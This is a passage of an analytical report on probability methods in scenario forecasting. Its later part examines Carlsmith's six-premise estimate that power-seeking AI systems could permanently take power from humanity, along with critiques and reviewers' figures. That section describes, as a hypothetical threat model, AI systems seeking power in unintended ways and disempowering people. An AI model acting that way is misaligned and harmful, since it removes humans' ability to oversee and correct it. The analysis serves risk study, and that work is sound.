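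The method requires a risk estimate for every scenario. For Dessel, a computer model could help with all 1,152, but if people had to make the estimates, the job would be enormous unless the consequences depended on only two or three factors. The calculation is also difficult, because a limit on a ratio involves products of unknown probabilities. In *Asiantuntija-arvioiden määrittäminen todennäköisyyspohjaiseen ristivaikutusarviointiin*, a thesis on questioning experts for this kind of analysis, Lyly (2020) expects larger studies to take much more time and effort and to be hard to run remotely. Even then, the resulting range may be too wide to settle the decision.

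### A single answer with a stated assumption

Roponen and Salo wanted one probability for each scenario, and they accepted incoherent answers. Like SMIC-74, their method finds the scenario probabilities that best fit the experts' judgments. It adds one factor at a time, which keeps each calculation small. They say that the equations are underdetermined, and their program starts its search from equal values so that the result stays close to a uniform distribution. For the shipyard, this gives a probability of about 0.125 that all three events occur.

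This is a better default than Sema's because it doesn't rule out scenarios without evidence. In the shipyard example, it amounts to assuming that the events have no combined effect beyond what the expert mentioned. It can still be badly wrong. Roponen and Salo also show how to find the highest probability that any chosen scenario could have while keeping the fitted pairwise probabilities. An analyst could use this to report the range next to the single figure.

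Experts can narrow the range with little effort by stating that one factor gives no further information about another once a third is known. If true, such a statement can replace a judgment about three events together. In Roponen and Salo's example of an imaginary island, the amount of nuclear power has no bearing on the need for energy storage once the amount of wind and solar power is known. If the shipyard's expert said that the oil price was irrelevant to the rival's closure once she knew about the new drilling area, t would have to be 0.125.

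They applied the method to the Finnish Defence Forces' use of 3D printing by 2035. Eleven factors with three outcomes each made 177,147 scenarios. A laptop calculated their probabilities in 3.9 seconds. Fitting all the scenarios at once had exhausted the memory of larger computers with only a few tens of thousands of scenarios. The calculation gave a 41 percent probability that printed spare parts would have no major role in either peace or crisis.

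The experts' answers contained several contradictions. For example, they judged that steady growth in the printing industry would maintain or raise the probability of each of the three possible changes in printing costs, although only one could happen. The method still produced results by finding the closest coherent fit to the answers, including a probability of 8.62 percent for the most likely combination of the seven factors outside the military's control. This figure is falsely precise, because the experts had answered on a seven-point scale, where moving one step changes a ratio by at least a quarter, and because part of the result depends on the preference for a uniform distribution.

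A test by Roponen and Salo shows how much that preference can matter. They generated ten random distributions over 6,561 scenarios, calculated the exact initial probabilities and pairwise ratios of each, and gave their program only those figures. The program reproduced all of them exactly. Its scenario probabilities were almost the same whatever order it took the factors in, but they differed significantly from the originals because the inputs left out all information about interactions among three or more factors. Random distributions are a deliberately hard case, and real events may well be more orderly. But an analyst who reruns the program and gets the same answer still can't tell from that whether the missing interactions exist.

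The only real solution is to ask the expert about them. In the 3D printing study, asking about every pair would have required 495 ratios, and asking about every group of three would have required 4,455. Roponen and Salo consider that infeasible in most cases, though they say it would be straightforward to add a few such judgments to the calculation. The shipyard example needs only one, the probability that the rival closes if the oil price stays high and the new area opens. If the expert answers 0.80, the platform has a 20 percent chance of making money.

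## Cross-impact balances, which drop probabilities

In 2001 Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher in Stuttgart, developed cross-impact balance analysis, a version of cross-impact analysis that doesn't ask experts for probabilities. It keeps the matrix but fills it with rough scores for how strongly one development promotes or hinders another. The method produces a short list of scenarios in which each development fits with the rest, but it doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. In *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2009) presents the simpler arithmetic as a response to critics who had objected to basing complex calculations on expert judgments.

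### Adding up influences

The method describes the future with descriptors, factors that can each be in one of several states. The car maker from the first section might use the city's policy, the car market and the charging network as descriptors. The invented scores below run from −3 for a strong hindrance to +3 for strong support, and each row shows how one state influences the states of the other descriptors.

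| Influence of | Ban | No ban | Electric leads | Petrol leads | Many chargers | Some | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | – | – | +2 | −2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| No ban | – | – | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Electric leads | −1 | +1 | – | – | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Petrol leads | +1 | −1 | – | – | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Many chargers | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | – | – | – |
| Some chargers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
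| Few chargers | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 | – | – | – |

A scenario combines one state from each descriptor, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 scenarios. To test one, the analyst adds up the scores that each state receives from the scenario's other descriptors. The scenario is consistent if every state in it has the highest total for its descriptor, or ties for the highest.

One scenario has no ban, electric cars in the lead and many chargers. A ban gets −1 from the electric cars and +2 from the chargers, a total of +1. Having no ban gets +1 and −2, a total of −1. The influences favour a ban, so the scenario is inconsistent.

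If the city does ban petrol cars, the scenario is consistent. The ban still has +1 against −1, electric cars have +4 against −4, and many chargers have +3 against 0 and −3. Only one of the other 11 scenarios is also consistent, the one with no ban, petrol cars in the lead and few chargers.

In this matrix, a ban helps electric cars, while electric cars weaken the case for a ban. These judgments would be incoherent as conditional probabilities, but the matrix can include both as scores because nobody uses them to calculate a joint probability.

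The consistent scenarios can also reveal indirect influences. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. Of the 243 combinations, two are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither directly influences the other.

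### Ties and small changes

Changing a judgment by a single point can change the results. Suppose the expert scores the effect of many chargers as +1 instead of +2 on a ban, and as −1 instead of −2 on no ban. With electric cars in the lead and many chargers, a ban and no ban now both total 0. Because the rule allows ties, both versions of the scenario are consistent. If she weakens the effect by another point, to 0, only the version without a ban is consistent. Moving one judgment two steps along a seven-point scale has switched the recommended future from a ban to no ban.

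A scenario's consistency value measures how close it is to such a switch. For each descriptor, analysts take the total for the state in the scenario and subtract the highest total among the rival states. The smallest difference is the consistency value. A value of 0 means a tie, and both consistent scenarios in the original matrix have a value of 2.

The scores have no natural unit. Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying the whole matrix by ten does not change the results, so a score of +2 has meaning only relative to other scores. Adding scores also assumes that two "weak" influences equal one "moderate" influence, which an expert who picked those labels from a list may never have considered.

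Adding scores also leaves out combined effects. In the coin example from the first section, event C occurs when two coins differ. No set of scores for the separate coins can reproduce that rule, because heads on one coin adds the same amount whichever way the other coin lands. Weimer-Jehle proves that a matrix with enough extra descriptors can represent any system with a finite number of states, but an analyst has to know about a combined effect before she can add a descriptor for it.

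### A test of the IPCC's climate scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, with scenarios based on four storylines. The A1 storyline has versions that rely on fossil fuels (A1FI), on other energy sources (A1T) or on a balance of the two (A1B). A2 describes a world of self-reliant regions with a growing population, B1 a converging world with cleaner technology, and B2 a world that favours local solutions.

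Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used cross-impact balances to check whether the assumptions in each IPCC storyline were consistent with each other. They split the storylines into separate elements and took the influence scores from published research instead of questioning a panel. A computer could then rank every combination of assumptions by consistency, including those the IPCC had not considered.

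The four storylines varied widely in consistency. The ranking also showed that the IPCC's set underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

Vanessa Schweizer had run an earlier version of the test for her doctoral thesis. In the *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, she wrote that some of the IPCC's scenarios described trends that would reinforce themselves, while others were unstable and looked more like transitional stages. She concluded that they were not equally plausible as long-term trends, although the IPCC had presented them as if they were.

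She also changed some of the scores to see which results held. The A1T scenarios, which had the lowest emissions, became much more consistent when she strengthened the influence of global environmental policy on the energy system, so their consistency depended heavily on one contestable judgment. Highly carbon-intensive futures, some with emissions possibly higher than any in the IPCC's set, remained perfectly consistent under the changes.

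Finding such gaps in a list of scenarios is the best use of the method described here. It doesn't require probabilities, and experts who write storylines by discussion could easily miss the gaps. But finding a gap doesn't predict that the missing scenario will happen. In 2010 Schweizer noted that global emissions had been tracking the highest rates the IPCC had considered. Emissions growth then slowed over the next decade, partly because solar and wind power became far cheaper than most researchers had expected. Someone building a matrix from the older literature would have had little reason to include that influence, however consistent the resulting coal-heavy futures were.

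### The Polycrisis Core Model

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has applied the method to the world in 2040. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) uses 11 descriptors, including the economy, world order, conflict, energy, food and health. Each has three to five states, 45 in all, which combine into 4.05 million possible scenarios. The team filled in over 1,800 scores themselves, drawing on data, published studies and other expert knowledge.

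Only 11 scenarios were consistent. Homer-Dixon and colleagues group nine of them as "Illiberal Decline", futures of poverty, inequality, authoritarianism and violence. A tenth, "Mad Max", is a general collapse. The last, which they call the Hope attractor, combines strong democracy, low violence, guided growth and a breakthrough in green technology.

They also calculated how many of the 4.05 million scenarios lead to each of the 11 consistent ones. The program starts from an inconsistent scenario, switches each descriptor to its highest-scoring state, and repeats this until nothing changes. A consistent scenario's weight is the number of starting points that lead to it.

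The table sorts the nine Illiberal Decline scenarios into groups whose members differ in only one descriptor. The shares are new calculations from the published weights.

| Where the starting points end | Consistent scenarios | The only difference between them | Share of starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated blocs, civil or proxy wars | 2 | Warming of 2.5–4 °C or above 4 °C | 36.8% |
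| Fragmented world order, civil or proxy wars, fossil fuels | 2 | Warming of 2.5–4 °C or above 4 °C | 29.6% |
| Fragmented world order, oil and gas past their peak | 3 | Type of violence | 4.4% |
| Consolidated blocs, international war | 2 | Illiberal democracy or strong autocracy | 4.2% |
| Mad Max | 1 | – | 13.3% |
| Hope | 1 | – | 0.3% |
| No consistent scenario | 0 | – | 11.4% |

A descriptor's totals depend only on the other ten descriptors. If two consistent scenarios differ only in that descriptor, its states in the two scenarios must have equal totals. These ties give all nine scenarios a consistency value of 0, and almost any small change to the scores would break them and leave at most four of the scenarios consistent.

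The scenario with the largest weight, a quarter of all starting points, combines fossil-fuel dependence with warming of 2.5–4 °C. If the team had given fossil-fuel dependence one more point of influence on warming above 4 °C, that scenario would no longer be consistent. Mad Max, with a consistency value of 1, and Hope, with 2, are slightly more robust to such changes.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect errors in the scores to be generally unbiased and so to tend to cancel out. That argument is reasonable for an average but weaker for a list of scenarios that a one-point change in a score can alter. The broad picture of decline may well hold even if individual scenarios do not. The researchers plan to publish the matrix with a justification for every score, so that anyone can enter other numbers and rerun the model.

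The meaning of the scores is also unclear. In Weimer-Jehle's method, a larger number means a stronger influence, but in the Polycrisis Core Model it means greater confidence that the influence exists. A weak influence that everyone is sure of could therefore score +3 and outweigh a powerful but disputed one at +2. A zero can mean that there is little or no influence, that opposing influences cancel, or that the team couldn't tell. Even in the last case, the program calculates as if there were no influence.

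The Hope attractor, whose existence Homer-Dixon and colleagues call "a finding of great significance", could be a product of how people score the matrix. People who fill in 1,800 cells may tend to assume that good things go together, as do bad things, for example that democracy promotes health and equality and that violence promotes hunger. Scores biased in this way would produce one mostly good future and one mostly bad one whatever the world was like. The team acknowledges that values inevitably influence its members' judgment, particularly with emotionally evocative scenarios, and says it is testing the model for bias. A useful test would be to have people score single cells without knowing which scenario they belong to.

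### Experts played by a language model

A matrix of this size takes a lot of expert time. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) gave the whole task to Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview in a study of Germany's energy transition up to 2050. Some researchers who model AI risk have also used simulated experts.

A single model played five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Ross and Ross instructed it to have the experts argue, record their dissent and then agree on an answer. The simulated panel chose 15 descriptors with three states each, such as the role of hydrogen and the strictness of climate policy, which makes 1,890 cells. The panel gave each cell a score from −3 to +3 and a confidence level from 1 to 5. Keeping the two separate avoids the confusion in the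 Polycrisis Core Model.

The program then ran 10,000 simulations in five-year steps. It drew each score at random from a range around the panel's figure, with a wider range where confidence was low, and added random shocks. The panel also supplied a rule for one combined effect, in which fast permits do more for the electricity grid if public acceptance is high.

The model then played ten stakeholders, including industry, unions and households, who compared four of the resulting pathways and chose one. In that pathway, Germany gets on course for net zero, hydrogen plays a limited role, and climate policy tightens only in 2045. The choice is weak evidence of what real stakeholders want, because the simulated ones had instructions to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050. Three more simulated experts turned the pathway into figures, such as carbon prices, for energy models.

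For validation, Ross and Ross offer a complete record of the discussions, more than 250,000 words long. A reader can look up the stated reason for any score, which is more than most human panels provide, but that reason may still be a bad one. Ross and Ross report no comparison with scores from human experts, and because one model played all five characters, their agreement doesn't count as five independent opinions. They mention that different models could play the different experts, which would help somewhat, although models trained on much the same text may share mistakes. The obvious test is to give a human panel the same 15 descriptors and compare the two matrices cell by cell.

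Another check is to repeat the run with different wording or another model, which would show how much the scores depend on those choices. Ross and Ross say that parallel runs need little extra effort.

### Whether language models give coherent probabilities

The scores in a balance matrix can't contradict one another as probabilities can, so there is no simple way to catch a careless panel, human or simulated. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested language models' probability forecasts for such contradictions. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for groups of forecasts tied together by a rule, such as the probabilities that an event will and will not happen. One check asked for two initial probabilities and both conditional probabilities, the same four numbers that Gordon's matrix contains for a pair of events. It was the only check on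 which GPT-4 was not more consistent than GPT-3.5.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured a language model's inconsistency as the profit someone could make by betting against its answers. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60 percent chance of winning the same election, a trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins. Forecasting systems that were more consistent by this measure also tended to be more accurate, which fits the earlier evidence from human forecasters.

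Much stronger models have since replaced the ones used in both studies, so the studies' error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the checks are still useful. An analyst using a language model to fill in a matrix of conditional probabilities could automatically apply the product rule to every pair and ask the model again about any pair that failed. Schindler's officers got bored with the questions, a problem that a simulated panel would avoid.

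### Consistency is not likelihood

Experts who use balance scores never have to reconcile their answers with the rules of probability. Gordon, however, valued contradictions because they made panelists reconsider what they had meant. Almost any table of scores is valid in the balance method, so experts rarely get that prompt.

The larger loss is that the method assigns no probability to a consistent scenario, and users keep trying to supply one. Homer-Dixon and colleagues call their stable scenarios "the world's most probable futures". They argue that a self-reinforcing state will last once the world reaches it. But the world may not have settled into any such state by 2040, and inconsistent scenarios can occur before it does.

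The weights can't substitute for probabilities. They count every starting point equally, including combinations that look nothing like the present, although a forecaster cares about where the world is now. They also depend on the rule the program uses to move from one scenario to the next. Weimer-Jehle describes four such rules, which all lead to the same consistent scenarios but can give them different weights.

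In *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain*, Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues (2023) show how much the results can depend on the way descriptors are updated. Their matrix has three descriptors, population, income and education, and 27 scenarios. One consistent scenario is a trap of high population, low income and low education (HLL). When all descriptors change at once, the only starting point that ends in the trap is the trap itself. When they change one at a time in a fixed order, six starting points end there. If these shares were read as probabilities, the chance of the trap would rise from 4 to 22 percent without any change in beliefs about population or education. Schweizer and colleagues accept statements that a scenario appears stable but advise against claims such as "Scenario HLL has probability 0.473".

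Modellers can make the same mistake with simulation shares. Ross and Ross plot the share of their 10,000 runs in each state, with confidence intervals, and suggest that modellers could use the results to weight groups of scenarios. With that many runs, a 95 percent interval around a share of 50 percent extends only about one percentage point either way. The interval is a clear case of false precision because it reflects only random variation in the draws, not possible errors in the scores.

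A follow-up, *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross 2026), shows how the shares change with the assumptions. Ross ran the same matrix 500 times under each of several set-ups. In most of them, almost no runs or none ended with high emissions in 2050. When the program redrew uncertain scores in every period, with uncertainty growing over time, 14 of the 500 runs (2.8 percent) ended that way. Ross states that such shares are not scenario probabilities, and that many of the settings behind them are conventional or illustrative.

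The lack of probabilities is a serious gap for some decisions. Ross cites an objection from Salo and colleagues, who built the nuclear waste method described in the previous section. They argue that approaches without probabilities can't guarantee a cautious estimate of risk, and that the consistency rules in these approaches may admit very few scenarios or none. As with Sema's shortlist, the scenarios left out may be the dangerous ones.

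An analyst could use the balance method to shortlist scenarios and then ask experts for the probability of each. The experts would also have to give a probability to everything left off the list, which in the Polycrisis Core Model is 4,049,989 scenarios.

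## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of AI risk

A forecaster who cares about only one scenario doesn't need to estimate the probability of every other. She can build a chained model by breaking that scenario into steps, estimating the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith built a much-discussed chained model of AI risk while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated a probability of about 5 percent that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with disastrous results.

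### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems he calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model is accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people.

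| Premise, by 2070 | Assumes | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | – | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 1 | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 1–2 | 40% | 20.8% |
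| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 1–3 | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 1–4 | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 1–5 | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

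The two premises at 40 percent, on alignment difficulty and disempowerment, lower the result the most. Without them, the product would be 32 percent. Carlsmith expected a completely safe APS system to be very hard to build, but he was much less sure that it would be hard to build one that behaved well just in the situations it would actually meet. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment. On disempowerment, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control.

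Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Giving all six premises a probability of 0.46 would produce the low figure, and 0.86 would produce the high one. By publishing the range and rounding 5.1 percent to "about 5", he avoided most of the false precision that critics found in cross-impact studies.

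In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 percent, without giving new probabilities for the premises. Even if he had become certain of the first two, the product of all six would have been only 9.9 percent, so he had probably raised at least one of the other four. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. His later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats holding back AI capabilities as one of three factors in developing advanced AI safely.

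Both risk figures are out of date. AI companies now compete to build agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the probabilities of 65 percent for the timelines premise and 80 percent for the incentives premise look low.

### Why the chain is always coherent

Carlsmith's chain can't violate the product rule because, unlike a cross-impact matrix, it doesn't include conditional probabilities in both directions for the same pair of events. He estimated the probability of strong incentives if APS systems are feasible, but he didn't need the probability that they are feasible if there are strong incentives. Any six numbers between 0 and 1 are therefore coherent. If he had typed 4 percent instead of 40 for disempowerment, the result would have fallen to half a percent, and checking the numbers for coherence wouldn't have caught the mistake.

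The chain also includes probabilities that pairwise methods leave out, such as that of a third event given the first two together. Carlsmith gives his third premise this kind of probability, and the probability of his sixth is conditional on all five earlier premises. The chain therefore fully determines the probability of this one scenario.

He paid for this by learning little about the other scenarios. The chain sorts the possible futures by the first premise that fails.

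| First premise to fail | Share of futures |
|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 35.0% |
| 2. Incentives | 13.0% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 31.2% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 7.3% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 8.1% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 0.3% |
| None | 5.1% |

For example, the model does not estimate how often AI systems would still do serious damage in the 31.2 percent of futures where alignment turns out not to be so hard.

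### Errors the product rule can't catch

Carlsmith acknowledged that some catastrophes could happen without all six premises being true, which makes his estimate a lower bound. A company might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that nobody found attractive to deploy. Researchers might build one out of curiosity, without strong incentives. A system that lacks one of the three APS properties might still seek power. He thought such routes would add a percentage point or two. Eli Lifland, one of the reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to comment on the report, estimated a 30 percent chance that all six premises hold and a 35 to 40 percent chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

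Imperfect conditioning could matter more. To estimate premise 5, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which four uncertain premises have already come true, and work out what else would probably be true of that world.

Suppose a forecaster considers three failures: a company deploys a dangerous system, its staff miss the warning signs, and the government reacts too late. She thinks society is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. Each failure has a probability of 0.80 in a careless society and 0.20 in a careful one, so its overall probability is 0.50. If she multiplies the three overall probabilities together, she gets 0.125.

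The right answer is 26 percent, the average of the 51.2 percent chance of all three failures in a careless society and the 0.8 percent chance in a careful one. The first failure is evidence that society is careless, so it should raise her probability for the second from 50 to 68 percent. After two failures, her probability for the third should be 76 percent. She can know to condition on the earlier steps and still raise her probabilities too little.

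Whether Carlsmith's premises share a cause like this is a matter of judgment. He suggested very fast AI progress and general incompetence in society's response as candidates. But he saw little connection between the technical difficulty of alignment and how soon APS systems arrive. If he is right, conditioning changes those probabilities less.

The wording of the premises is another source of error, as it was in the 1964 Delphi survey. Open Philanthropy told reviewers in its *Alignment report reviewer questions* that they would be giving rough probabilities for "imprecisely operationalized claims". One forecaster in a later study gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things. "Strong incentives" has no threshold, so two people who agree about the AI industry could give different probabilities.

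### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people should abandon this way of estimating. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, he argues that anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough stages leading to it, because people tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale. He adds that those who have read about overconfidence are especially reluctant to say 95 percent.

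With ten steps, this reluctance has a large effect.

| Probability of each step | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

A forecaster who believes 0.95 but writes 0.80 to sound modest turns a likely event into an unlikely one.

Yudkowsky's example was an article from August 2015 by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him about 75 percent. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably still pictured Trump as a weak candidate when imagining the later stages, although a Trump who had passed four stages would clearly be a strong one.

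A later wiki page, *Multiple stage fallacy*, adds that Silver's last stage, a struggle at the party convention, turned out to be unnecessary because Trump had won enough delegates to avoid one.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made the same charge against the AI estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. The answer then depends on the number of steps and on whether the person lists those needed for catastrophe or those needed for survival.

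| How the author arranges the argument | Chance of catastrophe if every step gets 50% |
|---|---|
| Six steps, all needed for catastrophe | 1.6% |
| Three steps, all needed for catastrophe | 12.5% |
| Three steps, all needed for survival | 87.5% |

Soares pointed out that 5 percent lies between the figures in the first two rows. This is weak evidence, because Carlsmith's probabilities were not all close to 50 percent and he gave reasons for each. The third row is a better objection. In Soares's example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent would put survival at only 22.5 percent.

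Carlsmith replied that the example depends on whether humanity needs all three. It might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance, and each such exception raises the chance of survival. The same question applies to his own premises, and he thought they were needed for catastrophe. He couldn't think of many plausible stories in which power-seeking AI destroys humanity's future without first causing a trillion dollars of damage.

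### The case for breaking the estimate up

Everyone in this dispute accepts that, by the chain rule, if the conditional probabilities are right, their product is right, however many there are. Yudkowsky argues that people get those probabilities wrong, and always in the same direction.

Asking for the whole probability at once can produce an overestimate instead, as it did in Fischhoff's experiment. A reader with a vivid picture of an AI takeover may give it 30 percent without noticing how many separate things have to go wrong. Carlsmith warned in his report that using very few premises can hide how much an argument depends on. It makes sense to split up a prediction like the one he used in reply to Soares, that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you.

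The blogger Jeff Kaufman defended the method because Yudkowsky had used one of his posts as an "egregious" example. The post estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps and that he saw only one realistic route to success. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the result had been high enough. But he conceded that it is very hard to imagine several surprising things happening and then update fully on them, and took this as a reason to trust such predictions less.

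*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that listing alternative routes to an outcome can inflate its estimated probability, just as listing necessary steps can shrink it. Suppose there are ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. If each has a probability of 0.05, the chance that at least one occurs is 40 percent. A forecaster who is reluctant to use extreme numbers might write 0.10 instead of 0.05, which raises her estimate to 65 percent.

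### How reviewers answered the same premises

Open Philanthropy's reviewers included philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers. Nine of the 12 gave a usable number for all six premises and for the overall risk by 2070. The products of their six premise estimates, shown below, were calculated for this report.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Own overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
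| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
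| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |

Eight of the nine gave an overall estimate that matches the product of their premise probabilities, apart from rounding. They probably just multiplied, so their overall estimates are not an independent check on the method.

Daniel Kokotajlo is the exception. His six answers multiply to 44 percent, but he put the overall risk at 65 percent, and he raised the multiple stage fallacy as a concern. The gap may come from catastrophes that the six premises don't cover, or from a feeling that his answers were too low. Small underestimates would be enough to explain it, since his answers have a geometric mean of 87 percent and six answers of 93 percent would multiply to about 65 percent.

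Some people do give extreme probabilities. David Thorstad assigned 0.1 percent to the premise about alignment difficulty and 0.5 percent to the one about disempowerment, and those two estimates are the main reason his total is one in five million. Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied, a very low estimate for any one of them makes the total very low, whether or not that estimate is justified.

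Soares made his own estimates using both the six-premise argument and a shorter version from Carlsmith's appendix. The shorter version keeps the first premise, drops the one about incentives, and combines the last three into one. Soares gave its three premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He gave the six premises 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent.

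The difference is a real inconsistency. He treated strong incentives as certain, so the alignment premise means the same thing in both versions, yet he gave it 95 percent in one and 90 percent in the other. He also gave the final premise of the short version 95 percent, while his probabilities for the three premises it replaces multiply to 90 percent. But only one person took the test, and he chose the numbers quickly after predicting that the longer version would give a lower answer.

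Carlsmith's own short version multiplies 65, 35 and 20 percent to get 4.6 percent, slightly below the long version's 5.1. It should be at least as high, because it covers every future in which all six premises are true, as well as some with no strong incentives. Rounding easily explains the difference, since using 23 percent instead of 20 for the last premise would close the gap.

The close match is a weak defence against Soares's charge, because Carlsmith deliberately made his answers consistent and admitted that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also restated the argument in positive terms, estimating the probability that each thing would not happen, and got a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. As Soares noted, this restatement uses the same breakdown, so it couldn't correct a bias caused by the breakdown.

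### The superforecasters' 1 percent

Open Philanthropy then gave the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to get a second opinion from superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Some were AI experts and some were not. Good Judgment published their individual answers under labels such as "AI Expert #10" and "Non-expert #8", which suggests at least 18 reviewers.

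They first read the report, wrote reviews and answered the questions alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could work as a team and challenge one another, and other superforecasters added their own judgments. Everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023. The published figures are medians of the final individual forecasts. The procedure resembles a Delphi survey, but with more open argument.

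| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Superforecasters' product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |
| All six | 5% | 1% | – |

The superforecasters' medians imply a 42 percent chance that the first three premises are all true, meaning that people will have strong incentives to build APS systems that are hard to make safe. That is twice Carlsmith's 21 percent. The medians also imply a 10 percent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster caused by misaligned AI. The superforecasters differed from Carlsmith mainly in thinking that people would probably contain the damage.

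The superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith most over disempowerment, which they put at 5 percent and he puts at 40 percent. The last premise matters less and is partly a moral question, since a forecaster has to decide how bad a future run by AI systems would be. A good record of predicting elections and wars doesn't obviously help with that. If the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 95 percent for the last premise, the product of their estimates would have been 0.5 percent instead of 0.2 percent.

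The forecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2 percent, but their median for all six together was 1 percent. These figures can differ even if every forecaster was coherent. Suppose three forecasters consider three premises, and each gives 0.90 to a different one and 0.10 to the other two. Each forecaster's own product is 0.009, but the median for every premise is 0.10, and the product of the medians is 0.001. Multiplying group medians can therefore give an answer that no member of the group believes. Some forecasters may also have given a higher overall figure because they distrusted multiplication, and the published medians aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Simulations such as Bates's in *Dissolving AI Risk* use the whole spread of answers instead.

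Carlsmith, whose own estimate was by then above 10 percent, wrote that the results had changed his view somewhat but not heavily. The forecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record as a guide to questions about the distant future. That doubt is fair, but it applies at least as much to his own numbers.

### What the separate answers show

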